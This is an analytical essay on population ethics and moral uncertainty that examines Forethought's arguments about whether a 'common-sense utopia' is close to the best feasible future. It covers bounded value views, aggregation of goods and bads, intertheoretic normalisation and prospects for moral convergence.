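Suppose the universe contains x units of good, with a total value of x/(1 + x), which rises quickly at first and never quite reaches 1. In an otherwise empty universe, 5 units are worth 0.83 and 10 units are worth 0.91, so a civilisation that creates 5 units when it could have created 10 gets 92 per cent of the value it could have had. Now suppose that distant aliens have already created a million units. If humanity creates 5 units instead of 10, it gets 50.00025 per cent of the gain it could have made. Humanity can then move the total only a short way along the curve, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. Doing half as much good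 is therefore almost exactly half as valuable, as it would be on a linear view.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion holds only if there is a lot of value elsewhere. That is likely on leading cosmological theories, on which the universe is far larger than the part we can observe. But it means that whether common-sense utopia is close to the best humanity can do depends on beings nobody on Earth will ever meet. Odder still, if the universe is infinite, the total might already be at the ceiling, and then nothing humanity did would add any value.

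### A ceiling on what humanity adds

Someone who wants to escape this can put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, ignoring whatever good exists elsewhere. If the ceiling is low enough, common-sense utopia can get most of the way to it. Such difference-making views have a well-known cost, which is that they violate stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. It is hard to see how the dominated prospect could be better. (MacAskill's footnote leaves out the idea of reaching a level and compares the chances of each exact value, but no pair of prospects could meet that condition.)

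For example, suppose a distant galaxy is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of good. Under one plan, humanity adds 10 units either way, so the total is 10 or 20. Under another, humanity adds 21 units if the galaxy contains 0 and nothing if it contains 10, so the total is 21 or 10. The second plan dominates because it gives the universe an even chance of 21 instead of 20, and the same even chance of 10. But suppose that, on a difference-making view, the value of adding d units is d/(10 + d). The first plan is then worth 0.5 for certain, while the second is worth 0.68 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 0.34. The first plan therefore ranks higher on this view.

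This is a strong objection if what matters is how good the universe turns out to be. It is weaker for someone who thinks humanity should care specifically about its own contribution, but they will have to explain why the people in the other galaxy don't count in the comparison.

Whether a difference-making view is easygoing depends on how it combines goods and bads. Separate aggregation applies the levelling-off curve to the total goods and to the total bads, then subtracts the second result from the first. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods first, then applies the curve once to the result.

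With the same curve, x/(1 + x), separate and joint aggregation disagree about whether a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad is better than one with 5 units of good and no bad. Separate aggregation gives the mixed future 0.91 minus 0.50, or 0.41, and the pure one 0.83. Joint aggregation gives the mixed future a net total of 9 and a value of 0.90, which is higher than the pure future's 0.83. The rankings differ because, under separate aggregation, more good adds little value at these levels, while the first unit of bad subtracts as much value as the first unit of good adds.

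Forethought applies this to a civilisation that fills all 10²² star systems. Suppose one star system's worth of good gets halfway to the ceiling, as it must if common-sense utopia is mostly great. Then one star system's worth of bad gets halfway to the equivalent limit on disvalue. If a single star system is bad, the goods in the others add up to almost 1, the bads subtract about 0.5, and the future is not mostly great, even though only one part in 10²² of it is bad. If bads have no limit, or a much larger one, an even smaller amount of bad is enough. On such a view, an enormous civilisation must be almost perfectly free of bads to be mostly great.

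### How high is the ceiling?

That startling number comes from putting the ceiling as low as common-sense utopia. Let K be the number of star systems, put to ideal use, that would bring humanity halfway to the ceiling. With G star systems' worth of good and B of bad, the value before rescaling is

$$\frac{G}{G+K}-\frac{B}{B+K}$$

The table shows what a mostly-great future then requires, for new calculations with different values of K.

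| Star systems needed to get halfway to the ceiling | Share that must go to ideal goods, if there are no bads | Share that can go to bads, if the rest is ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10²² | 1 in 10²² |
| 5 × 10¹¹ (an average galaxy) | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 20 billion |
| 10²⁰ | 1% | 1% |
| 10²² | 33% | 23% |
| No ceiling (linear) | 50% | 25% |

If the ceiling on value is low, a mostly-great future needs few goods but can contain very few bads. As the ceiling rises, it can contain more bads but needs more goods. Forethought says that a ceiling high enough to allow many bads would make the view nearly linear, and so fussy again. But an intermediate ceiling can allow some bads without requiring most of the possible good. With K at 10²⁰, a civilisation could fill the reachable universe, get only 2 per cent of the possible good out of it, turn a thousandth of it to bads, and still have a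 mostly-great future, worth 0.58. Whether that view is fussy depends on how good the likely uses of resources are and how common the bads are, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve alone.

MacAskill's other reply to views of this kind is better. If K is 10²⁰, common-sense utopia is worth about 10⁻²⁰ and the one-in-100,000 gamble still beats it. The view therefore doesn't capture the intuitions that made a ceiling attractive, and it would need some other motivation.

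Separate aggregation also requires choosing which units to sort into goods and bads. OscarD finds it quite implausible, partly because it is hard to say whether the units should be moments, whole lives or galaxies. If they are moments, every headache counts as a bad, and no realistic civilisation would keep bads below one part in 10²². If they are whole lives, a society in which everyone has an excellent life contains no bads, even if people get headaches. Forethought's conclusion that separately aggregating views are fussy is therefore much stronger for moments than for lives.

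### The easygoing view and its price

Joint aggregation with a low ceiling gives an easygoing view, because a civilisation could contain a substantial share of bads and still have far more net good than it needs to approach the ceiling.

The drawback is what Forethought calls scale-tipping. Suppose that at small scales one unit of good makes up for one unit of bad. A future with a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness that exactly balance has a value of 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star brings the net total to a single star system's worth of good, which makes the whole future mostly great. It is hard to believe that so small an addition could make such a difference to a future that still contains a million galaxies of misery.

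OscarD proposed a view that avoids this, though he says it isn't fully worked out. On this view, a future's value is its average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population size that levels off. In the balanced future, average wellbeing is about 0, and a single happy star system hardly changes it. MacAskill agreed that the view avoids scale-tipping and noted that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a version of it. But MacAskill objected that the view must be difference-making to avoid being linear in practice, that it isn't separable, and that it probably makes near-term extinction look very good. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses and said they were part of why he favoured the total view.

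Another reason to doubt that this view makes common-sense utopia nearly as good as possible is that value levels off with the number of people, but not with how well off they are. If some possible minds could have a thousand times the wellbeing of happy humans, a large human civilisation would be worth about a thousandth of the best future. Limited size and occasional misery matter little on this view, but the fat-tail argument still applies in full.

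The worry about extinction applies to any view with a low ceiling on good and no limit on bad. If K is one star system and bads add up without limit, the best possible future is worth about 1, and an average galaxy full of misery is worth about −500 billion. A one-in-500-billion chance of the miserable galaxy would then cancel out a near-certain chance of the best future. MacAskill adds that extinction might not be the better option if aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe and were more likely than humans to fill it with suffering.

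A theory that also limits how bad a universe can be runs into what Forethought calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the universe is empty or that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. They can do nothing, or adopt a plan that creates one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. If there is enough suffering already, a trillion more suffering lives barely lower the total value, so the plan has higher expected value than doing nothing. MacAskill thinks everyone has to accept fanaticism, give up maximising expected value, or live with this problem.

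If so, faults must count against other views as well as the easygoing one. The total view is fanatical, and MacAskill lists several of its other implications that he finds very unintuitive. Forethought's survey shows that easygoing views occupy a small part of the space of theories, but that doesn't show how likely they are to be true. Someone who is very confident that a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be could treat that judgement as evidence for whatever theory implies it, provided they are more confident of it than they are that scale-tipping is absurd.

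### A bounded view that counts variety

The most developed bounded alternative is MacAskill's Saturation View, which places each kind of experience on a map of possible experiences. Good experiences add value at their own place on the map and at nearby places, up to a limit. The total value of the goods is the sum over the whole map. The theory calculates a separate total for the bads in the same way and subtracts it from the total for the goods.

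This theory is an exception to two of the steps above. It caps the total value of the universe, but it need not be linear in practice, because alien lives don't reduce the value human lives can add unless the two are similar. It also aggregates goods and bads separately, yet one bad star system wouldn't ruin the future's value, because a few kinds of suffering affect only a small part of the range of possible lives.

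Even so, MacAskill argues in a follow-up to Forethought's draft that it would make the target very narrow. A future of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human-inspired, because most possible forms of life might be alien or artificial.

That conclusion depends on how the map is drawn. In the draft's toy version, which has nine kinds of experience, a civilisation that endlessly copies one kind can approach a value of 6 out of 9, which would be mostly great. A mostly great future is much harder to reach on the full theory, because MacAskill assumes that each experience covers only a tiny part of the map. The theory also lets the amount of value each region can hold vary, and if the regions for human-like experiences held most of the value, a diverse human future could be mostly great. MacAskill treats these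 features as mathematical devices that should fit considered moral judgements, so they can't be independent evidence that the target is narrow.

Another objection to the theory, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is that moving from a uniform world to a varied one makes some people worse off and no one better off. MacAskill replies that most people would choose a varied life over one perfect moment repeated forever, even though each repetition would be better than the moment it replaced. This reply will satisfy only those who think a world of many people should be judged as if it were one life.

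### Views that do not fit the scale

The gamble-based scale excludes views that cannot rank every pair of futures, and MacAskill leaves those views to further work. Suppose someone values both contemplation and discovery but thinks there is no exact rate for trading one against the other. Common-sense utopia might be worth 0.2 on some reasonable weightings and 0.9 on others. An even gamble between the best future and extinction would then be neither better nor worse than common-sense utopia, nor exactly as good. The claim that common-sense utopia falls far short of the best future would be neither clearly true nor clearly false.

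Incompleteness also undermines the idea of a best feasible future, because defining one by percentile requires ranking all the futures. There might be many futures that no other future beats. That could make the target wider, since reaching any of them would be enough. But a future that does badly on every reasonable weighting would still miss the target, and this might include a civilisation of beings who feel nothing.

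Person-affecting views make a bigger difference. On the strictest of them, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone who would exist anyway, so creating happy people adds nothing. The best feasible future is then the one that is best for people alive today, regardless of how large the future is. A rich society might come close to that fairly easily, unless people could have lives vastly longer or more intense than those they would choose. However, many people with this intuition also think that creating miserable people makes the world worse. If so, bads accumulate as civilisation grows but goods do not, much as they would if there were a low limit on good and none on bad. A galactic civilisation in which one life in a million was miserable could then be worse than extinction.

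Such views also have trouble with the scale. Suppose a world without Ann is exactly as good as one where she exists with a wellbeing of 5, and as good as one where she has a wellbeing of 10. Then the two worlds with Ann must be equally good, although the second is better for her and no worse for anyone else. The usual reply is that adding Ann makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good, which is another form of incompleteness.

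Satisficing, the idea that good enough is good enough, does not by itself make the target wider. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, describes it as a view about which acts are permissible. It allows people to bring about any outcome above a satisfactory threshold, whereas maximising requires the best outcome they can achieve. A satisficer can therefore agree that common-sense utopia has a trillionth of the attainable value and still deny that anyone must aim higher. The claim that outcomes above the threshold are no better than each other is a claim about value, and amounts to a bounded view on which value abruptly stops increasing at the threshold.

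Finally, someone might reject using gambles to measure value. They could think that the best future contains ten times as much good as common-sense utopia, and still want an 80 per cent chance of it before giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The essays' scale would then put common-sense utopia at 0.8 and count this person as easygoing, although they believe that common-sense utopia lacks nine-tenths of the possible good. The scale combines how much good a future contains with how much caution is appropriate in pursuing it, so a future can score highly even if most of the possible good is missing. That may be harmless for choices under risk, where both matter.

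Linear views would keep their result without using gambles to measure value, because separability provides another measure. If each galaxy's value is independent of the others, twenty billion equally good galaxies contain twenty billion times the value of one. Bounded views have no such alternative, because their supporters need the gambles to establish how fast value levels off.

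## How should someone unsure between these theories weigh them?

A reader might put some credence in linear views and some in bounded ones. When people are unsure about a fact, the usual advice is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Doing the same with theories of value is hard because they have no common unit.

Neither the total view nor the average view settles how its scores should be compared with the other's. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* illustrates this with two populations. One has four people with an average wellbeing of 50, and the other has sixteen with an average of 25. Their scores are 200 and 400 on the total view, and 50 and 25 on the average view. If someone has equal credence in the two views, the larger population comes out 87.5 points ahead. But multiplying the average view's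 scores by a million would leave it the same view, and the smaller population would then win easily.

Forethought shows how much depends on the choice of scale, using three simplified theories with a credence of one third each. The unbounded theory sets no limit on how good or how bad a future can be, the doubly bounded theory limits both, and the capped-good theory limits only how good it can be, so the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good.

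Suppose humanity has two options. The safe option gives a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. The last two columns of the table are new calculations. They count a near-best future as 1 and treat dystopia as the worst feasible future, which is a severe assumption because most dystopias would be less bad than that.

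| Theory | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Doubly bounded | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Capped-good | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The obvious method is to average these numbers without adjusting them. Common-sense utopia then has a value of 0.533, so it barely counts as mostly great. The safe option averages 0.53. The ambitious one averages −333, which is far worse than extinction.

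Nearly all of that gap comes from how bad dystopia is on the capped-good theory. If dystopia were worth −3 on that theory, the ambitious option would be very slightly ahead. With dystopia at −10,000, the ambitious option would win only if the probability of dystopia fell below about one in 20,000, with the probability of extinction rising by the same amount.

### Other ways to set the scale

Averaging the numbers as they stand arbitrarily assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on every theory. Range normalisation instead assumes that the gap between the worst and best feasible futures is the same on every theory. The ambitious option then scores higher, by 0.17 to 0.14, because the capped-good theory's enormous range shrinks to match the others.

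Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, judge methods of putting moral theories on a common scale by a principle of "equal say", on which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They argue that range normalisation, which equalises the gap between each theory's best and worst options, violates this principle. In their example, Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarianism whose best and worst options are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 per cent credence in a theory that sorts nearly all acts into the permissible and the absolutely wrong, and counts lying as absolutely wrong. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad, on the absolutist theory, as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. It therefore forbids Sophie to lie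 to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism is only one in a hundred million.

They prefer to equalise variance, which measures how widely a theory's values are spread around their average. Their reasoning is partly geometric. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on any choice, so a theory's influence can be measured by its distance from the nearest such theory. On the ordinary definition of distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Other definitions support other methods, including range normalisation, so their case does not rest on geometry alone. They also show that equalising variance makes a tiny increase in credence equally valuable for every theory, by that theory's own standard.

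Variance depends on how likely each outcome is. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use the same prior, the probabilities a person would assign before having any evidence, for every decision. If people instead rescaled the theories separately for each decision, they could choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Also, no decision could then matter more than another under any theory.

The choice of prior can decide which of the two options comes out ahead. Suppose the best feasible future has a prior probability of 10 per cent and dystopia 0.5 per cent, with the rest split equally between common-sense utopia and extinction. The safe option is then barely ahead, at 0.65 to 0.64. Forethought, using its own assumptions, also finds the safe option slightly better. But if the prior probability of dystopia is 1 per cent, the ambitious option wins by 0.74 to 0.63. Making dystopia more likely in the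 prior increases the spread of the capped-good theory, which then counts for less after rescaling. It seems odd that a higher prior probability of dystopia should weaken the case for avoiding it.

Another approach is to compare the theories in pairs, using something that has the same value on both. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that bads have the same value on the unbounded and capped-good theories, since both count them in proportion to their amount. Goods seem to have the same value on the capped-good and doubly bounded theories, since any reason for putting the ceiling in one place applies equally to both. These two comparisons put all three theories on one scale. The worst feasible future must then be −10,000 on the unbounded theory, as it is on the capped-good theory, so the best becomes +10,000 on the unbounded theory and remains 1 on the other two. The ambitious option then wins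 by about 1,667 to 167.

This natural way to compare the theories assumes that two theories that agree on every choice between bads also agree on how much those choices matter. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord reject this assumption in their book *Moral Uncertainty*. They accept that any theory has an "amplified" version that ranks everything in the same way but on which everything matters, say, a thousand times as much. If they are right, agreement about bads is compatible with any ratio between the theories' scales, and the pairwise method needs a further reason to prefer the simplest ratio.

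The table summarizes the results. Each row has its own unit, so values can be compared only within a row. The last column gives the combined value of common-sense utopia as a fraction of the best feasible future.

| What is equal on every theory | Safe option | Ambitious option | Common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | 0.53 |
| Gap from worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
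| Variance, with dystopia at 0.5% in the prior | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Variance, with dystopia at 1% in the prior | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Shared judgements, pair by pair | 167 | 1,667 | 0.0003 |

The disagreement is mostly about dystopia. If the ambitious option's 10 per cent chance of dystopia were added to its chance of extinction instead, the option would win in every row, even though its total chance of extinction would be 30 per cent.

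### What if the universe turns out to be bigger?

Forethought gives an argument against any scale that depends on the best or worst feasible future. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded theory, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. Someone who kept its value at 1 would have to divide all other values on that theory by the same factor, so common-sense utopia would fall from 0.0001 to less than 10⁻¹³, while on a theory with a low ceiling it would stay at 0.8. When choosing between two policies with known effects on Earth, this person would give the unbounded theory less than a billionth of its former weight, only because they had learned that the universe was larger.

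This seems a good reason to reject those scales. The pairwise method avoids the problem because it sets the theories' scales by the value of particular goods and bads, which doesn't change with the size of the universe. Equalising variance also avoids it, provided the prior stays fixed when the astronomers report their discovery.

But a prior formed before any evidence has to include universes much larger than ours. If it gives a one-in-a-million chance to a universe with a trillion times the resources, that possibility alone multiplies the unbounded theory's standard deviation by about a billion. Equalising variance then divides the theory's influence in our universe by about a billion. If the prior includes infinite amounts of value, the variance may be undefined.

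In a footnote, Forethought describes a reply that reaches a similar result through a different argument. In it, advocates of each theory divide up influence before they know what the world is like. Advocates of unbounded theories would want the most influence in worlds where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps infinitely more. In exchange, they would give up influence in worlds like ours, where less value is possible. Unbounded theories should then have very little influence on what people do here.

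One difficulty with the reply is that nobody made this bargain, so a person who now knows roughly what their world is like, and thinks the unbounded theory may be true of it, gets nothing in return for ignoring that theory. The reply also depends on this world being small by comparison, but some of the speculative routes to infinite value would be open to people here if they worked. Still, the reply does show that giving theories equal influence across all possible worlds can leave one of them with almost none in this world.

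### Should the theory with the highest stakes decide?

On the pairwise scale, the ambitious option wins if the credence in the unbounded theory is more than about 18 per cent of the credence in the capped-good theory. This ignores the doubly bounded theory, whose stakes are tiny by comparison.

Greaves and Ord find a similar pattern throughout population ethics. In one of their cases, an action slightly benefits people alive now but risks human extinction. On the total view, the loss from extinction grows without limit as the possible future population grows. On any rival view in their comparison that favours the action, the gain is limited. If someone has 1 per cent credence in the total view, and at most 1 unit is at stake on any rival view, the total view determines the choice once more than 99 units are at stake on it. The total view comes to dominate in this way on any scale for comparing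 the views that doesn't itself change with population size. Its dominance favours safety in their case, but in Forethought's example the dominance of the unbounded theory favours the gamble, because so little of the possible value lies in common-sense utopia.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, welcomes the dominance of unbounded theories and takes it further. He argues that getting ten billion units of value if value is unbounded is better than getting 50,000 units if it is bounded. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value if value is unbounded is better still, so it also beats the 50,000 units. He concludes that an uncertain person should mostly act as if value were unbounded. A commenter, Michael O'Connor, objected that this assumes a single scale for value across theories. Bentham's Bulldog replied that he needs only a few clear comparisons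 between outcomes on different theories. But even one such comparison limits how the scales relate, which is what his opponents dispute. His argument is also a problem for anyone who wants unbounded theories to dominate because of what is at stake in the reachable galaxies, since it implies that any chance of infinite value would make all those galaxies negligible.

The philosopher Calvin Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, treats this kind of result as a reason to doubt averaging. Suppose someone is 99.999 per cent confident in a moderate theory, on which one act scores 10 and another 5. They give the remaining 0.001 per cent to a fanatical theory, on which the scores are 5 and a million. The first act then averages about 10 and the second about 15. Averaging therefore favours the second act, even though the person is almost certain it is worse. They can't easily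 dismiss every such theory, because an amplified version of a theory explains moral judgements exactly as well as the original, so little evidence could count against it.

Equalising variance would stop the fanatical theory from taking over, but Baker objects that it also removes differences in stakes that ought to matter. He imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's very demanding view of what the rich owe the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that tells people to take it easy. Equalising variance gives the two outlooks the same influence, but intuitively this person should give much more of their time and money to helping others than to bowling. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson adds, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that equalising variance can recommend a series of choices with lower expected value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person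 has any credence in.

Some ways of handling moral uncertainty don't involve averaging. One is to follow whichever theory seems most likely, but that gives no answer here because all three have a credence of one third. Greaves and Ord also point out that someone who follows a favourite theory with only 10 per cent credence might choose an option they are 90 per cent sure is much worse. Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, who debate and bargain. Two thirds of the delegates would prefer the safe option to the ambitious one. But delegates for the capped-good theory would give up almost anything to remove the chance of dystopia, and delegates for the unbounded theory would give up a lot for a better chance of a near-best future, so they might well agree on an option with a lower risk of both dystopia and missing a near-best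 future.

### How much of the fussy verdict survives?

Forethought cautiously concludes that, among options better than extinction, unbounded theories should carry more weight than bounded ones. This clearly holds on the pairwise scale, but when the theories are scaled by variance it depends on the prior. If the prior gives the best future a 10 per cent chance and dystopia 0.5 per cent, the gap between extinction and the best future is about 1.4 times as large on the unbounded theory as on the doubly bounded one. If dystopia has a 1 per cent chance and the other three outcomes are equally likely, the gap is slightly smaller on the unbounded theory. The conclusion therefore depends partly on near-best futures having a low prior probability.

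On the extinction-to-best scale, the value of common-sense utopia is roughly 0.8 times one's credence in the two bounded theories. It is below 0.5 if that credence is below about 63 per cent, and only 0.16 if the credence is 20 per cent. So someone who accepts Forethought's criticisms of easygoing views will get a fussy answer even on the scale least favourable to one. On the pairwise scale, 1 per cent credence in the unbounded theory is enough to give common-sense utopia less than 1 per cent of the value of the best future.

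Most of these methods give a different answer for someone with 80 per cent credence in the doubly bounded theory and 20 per cent in the unbounded one. On the scale from extinction to the best future, they would value common-sense utopia at 0.64. If they instead equalised the theories' variance, using a prior that gives dystopia a probability of 0.5 per cent, they would value it at about 0.59. Uncertainty alone gives them no reason to think that common-sense utopia falls far short of the best future, unless they also accept a scale on which much more is at stake under unbounded theories.

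## Would people aim at the best future, or bargain their way to it?

Forethought's earlier arguments suggest that mostly-great futures may be a tiny fraction of the possible ones. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that they may still be fairly likely, if people aim for them or if something else pushes society that way. For example, hardly any of the ways to shape a lump of metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to make them. Wings also evolved more than once without anyone aiming for them.

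The simplest route to the best future is convergence, in which most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. A society would miss the target if it agreed on the wrong view, or if it found the right view but didn't care. People must want to promote the good de dicto, meaning that they would change their aims if they learned that something else was better. Many philosophers call this motive a fetish, because they think decent people care about their friends and about justice, not about "the good", whatever that turns out to be. Forethought replies that if the target is narrow, hitting it would be a coincidence unless some people were trying to.

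*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the hope of convergence is common. MacAskill was surprised by how many people told him there would be quite a good chance of a near-best future even if one person ruled the whole world. He and Moorhouse think convergence is pretty unlikely.

### Agreement and progress so far

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, and many of their disagreements are about facts rather than values. Two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But people may agree on health and wealth because both are useful for almost any purpose. This agreement, like the agreement between theories of wellbeing, could end once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly.

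Some of the agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressured it to stop. In 1890 its president said he had received a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. This kind of pressure does eventually change sincere beliefs, but it moves them towards the views of whoever is most powerful.

Forethought adds that people have hardly begun to reflect. Two walkers who leave the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. A footnote models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. Walkers who kept to straight lines would be about 16,000 times as far apart after a hundred miles as after ten metres, while random walkers would be only about 127 times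 as far apart. Both models assume that nothing pulls the walkers in any particular direction. If good arguments drew people towards certain views, even weakly, the distance between random walkers would eventually stop growing. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether such a pull exists, so the model illustrates the pessimistic answer but is not evidence for it.

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, a philosophy paper, argues that moral views can converge for reasons that have nothing to do with rational debate. It grants that people seem to agree on more moral issues than they used to, with the decline of slavery as an example, but this apparent progress may not be evidence that people are drawn towards the truth. Forethought suggests several other reasons for it, none of which would keep moving people towards the truth. Liberal values may have spread by luck, and a German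 victory in the Second World War might have spread different ones. Industrial economies may reward egalitarian societies, in which case the trend could stop once human labour has no economic value. Or trade and the fear of war may reward conformity.

Modern values also shaped the people who now judge that history has improved, so the improvement they see could be an illusion. Forethought quotes the writer Douglas Hofstadter on friends watching the sun set over the sea. Each sees a line of orange glints on the water pointing straight at them, and feels lucky to be standing in the right place.

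Moral views may not even be converging. A 2024 paper by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that over forty years Western countries have grown more accepting of things like divorce and homosexuality, while acceptance in Africa and Asia has been flat or falling. Forethought cites the paper but warns that it has not vetted it. Some moral views also count part of modern history as a change for the worse. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would have over a billion people, and a total utilitarian could regard the missing lives as an enormous loss.

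Forethought's most persuasive reply is that much past progress happened because groups that suffered from discrimination and cruelty protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens and people who will never exist can't do any of that, and designers could make digital minds that never complain and even enjoy a servitude that is nonetheless bad. So this source of progress is missing from some of the choices that matter most for the long run.

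OscarD, another commenter on the essay about narrow targets, was more hopeful. He thought that people who are richer, happier and less damaged by their childhoods have more capacity to think about ethics, and that a minority who seek the good could steadily influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse answered that, even for the very rich, thinking about ethics competes with other ways to spend leisure, and that the most persuasive moral views may not be the right ones. OscarD replied that the right views needn't be the most persuasive. If they are no less persuasive than their rivals on average, a few people who pursue the truth can still shift moral views in a consistent direction when other changes are random. That seems right, but a small influence takes a long time to have much effect, and, as he acknowledged, somebody has to be able to tell which direction is right.

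### Advice, wealth and patience

Advanced AI could make people much better at reflection. In a passage that Forethought quotes, Nick Bostrom compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. With enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years, from different starting points. This might end moral disagreement if it persists because ethics is too hard for human brains.

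But people would have to want the results. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. Similarly, someone buying their partner a birthday present might strongly suspect that, after long reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger. They would probably buy the present anyway. An AI could try to explain why their wiser self disagrees, but Forethought compares the difficulty to that of explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

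A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the argument assumes people will stay overconfident in their moral views, when greater intelligence should make them better calibrated. Forethought replied that people might still not act on the right views. Both have a point, because better calibration helps only people who already have some desire to promote the good de dicto, meaning whatever turns out to be good. Someone who pursues an ideology because they believe it is right has a reason to investigate if they learn that it has only an even chance of being right, but someone who simply likes the ideology does not.

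AI advice might also be bad. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one commenter warned that AI could be worse at philosophy than at other subjects, because training requires a lot of data or quick feedback, and philosophy has little of either. The commenter added that such an AI might even set philosophy back by persuading people of bad arguments. Another participant expected AI to speed up philosophy more than experimental science, because philosophy requires only thought, and thought AI systems were pretty good at it so far. Moorhouse agreed that there was much work to do, because people can't train an AI on the right answers when they don't agree on what good moral reasoning looks like.

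Wealth gives another reason for hope. People tire of spending on themselves, but someone who wants to help others can usually help twice as many with twice the money. Forethought writes this as

$$U = f(x) + y$$

where x is spending on oneself, y is spending on others, and the curve f gets flatter as x increases. At some point another dollar does more for U as part of y than as part of x, and every dollar after that goes to others. If someone reaches this point at $10 million and then comes to own $10 billion, they will give away 99.9 per cent of it.

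Billionaires give away only around $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion of wealth would yield at a real return of 5 per cent. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that much greater wealth won't greatly raise the share that people spend on others. It is very weak evidence, because the $50 billion comes largely from an estimate that everyone with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022. Forethought attributes about a quarter of that giving to billionaires because they hold about a quarter of the group's wealth. This assumes that billionaires give the same share of their wealth as the rest of the group, so the figure can't show whether the share rises with wealth.

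Billionaires also reinvest most of their income. One guess, given in a footnote, is that philanthropy makes up 20 to 50 per cent of their spending. If so, they spend between $100 billion and $250 billion a year and reinvest at least $550 billion. The abundance argument is about where the reinvested money eventually goes, which the 6 per cent figure doesn't measure.

Forethought's other reply is much stronger. Non-altruistic desires can also grow with a person's resources. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want more galactic art than a rival has. Suppose a person has one of these desires as well as an altruistic one, and both are linear. Once their spending on ordinary comforts levels off, all their remaining money goes to the stronger linear desire. If they care 1 per cent more about owning galaxies than about helping others, under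 the formula they spend nothing on others. Real people would probably divide their money less starkly, but abundance favours altruism only to the extent that no such desire competes with it.

In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argues that natural selection favours patient people, meaning those who care about the distant future. He rejects the common idea that it must favour selfishness, because people have the same reason to survive and gather resources now whatever they want from that future. Those who care about it have an advantage because they save more, have more children as a way of influencing it, and use politics to shape the next century rather than to win today. He thinks selection hasn't had this effect yet because people pass on their values so badly. Children form their own views, and a foundation's new staff gradually pull it back towards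 what most people want. Machines that could copy values exactly would change this. When a commenter asked whether people's current values would survive the transition to such machines, Christiano put the chance above 50 per cent, but not as high as 90.

But patient people aren't necessarily good. They may be devoted to a misguided ideology or to their own distant future, and it could even be right to discount later years. They may also have too little time to build up their wealth. If they started with a millionth of the world's wealth and it grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, they would need about 1,400 years to own half. If people divide up space within decades of building advanced AI, as Forethought thinks possible, the patient would still own only a tiny share by then.

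### If there are moral facts

These replies rest on a more general argument, which has two cases. If moral realism is true, there are facts about value for everyone to discover, so shared beliefs are more likely. But those facts don't depend on what anyone wants, and Forethought expects the correct view to strike most people as weird or even alien, so they might choose not to act on it.

How people would decline to aim for the best future depends on how moral belief relates to motivation. Internalists think that sincerely believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motivation not to do it. If so, people can avoid that motivation by not finding out that an act is wrong, which may be why many of us dislike lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. In that case, everyone could accept the correct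 moral view and carry on as before, like people who agree that they should give more to charity but don't.

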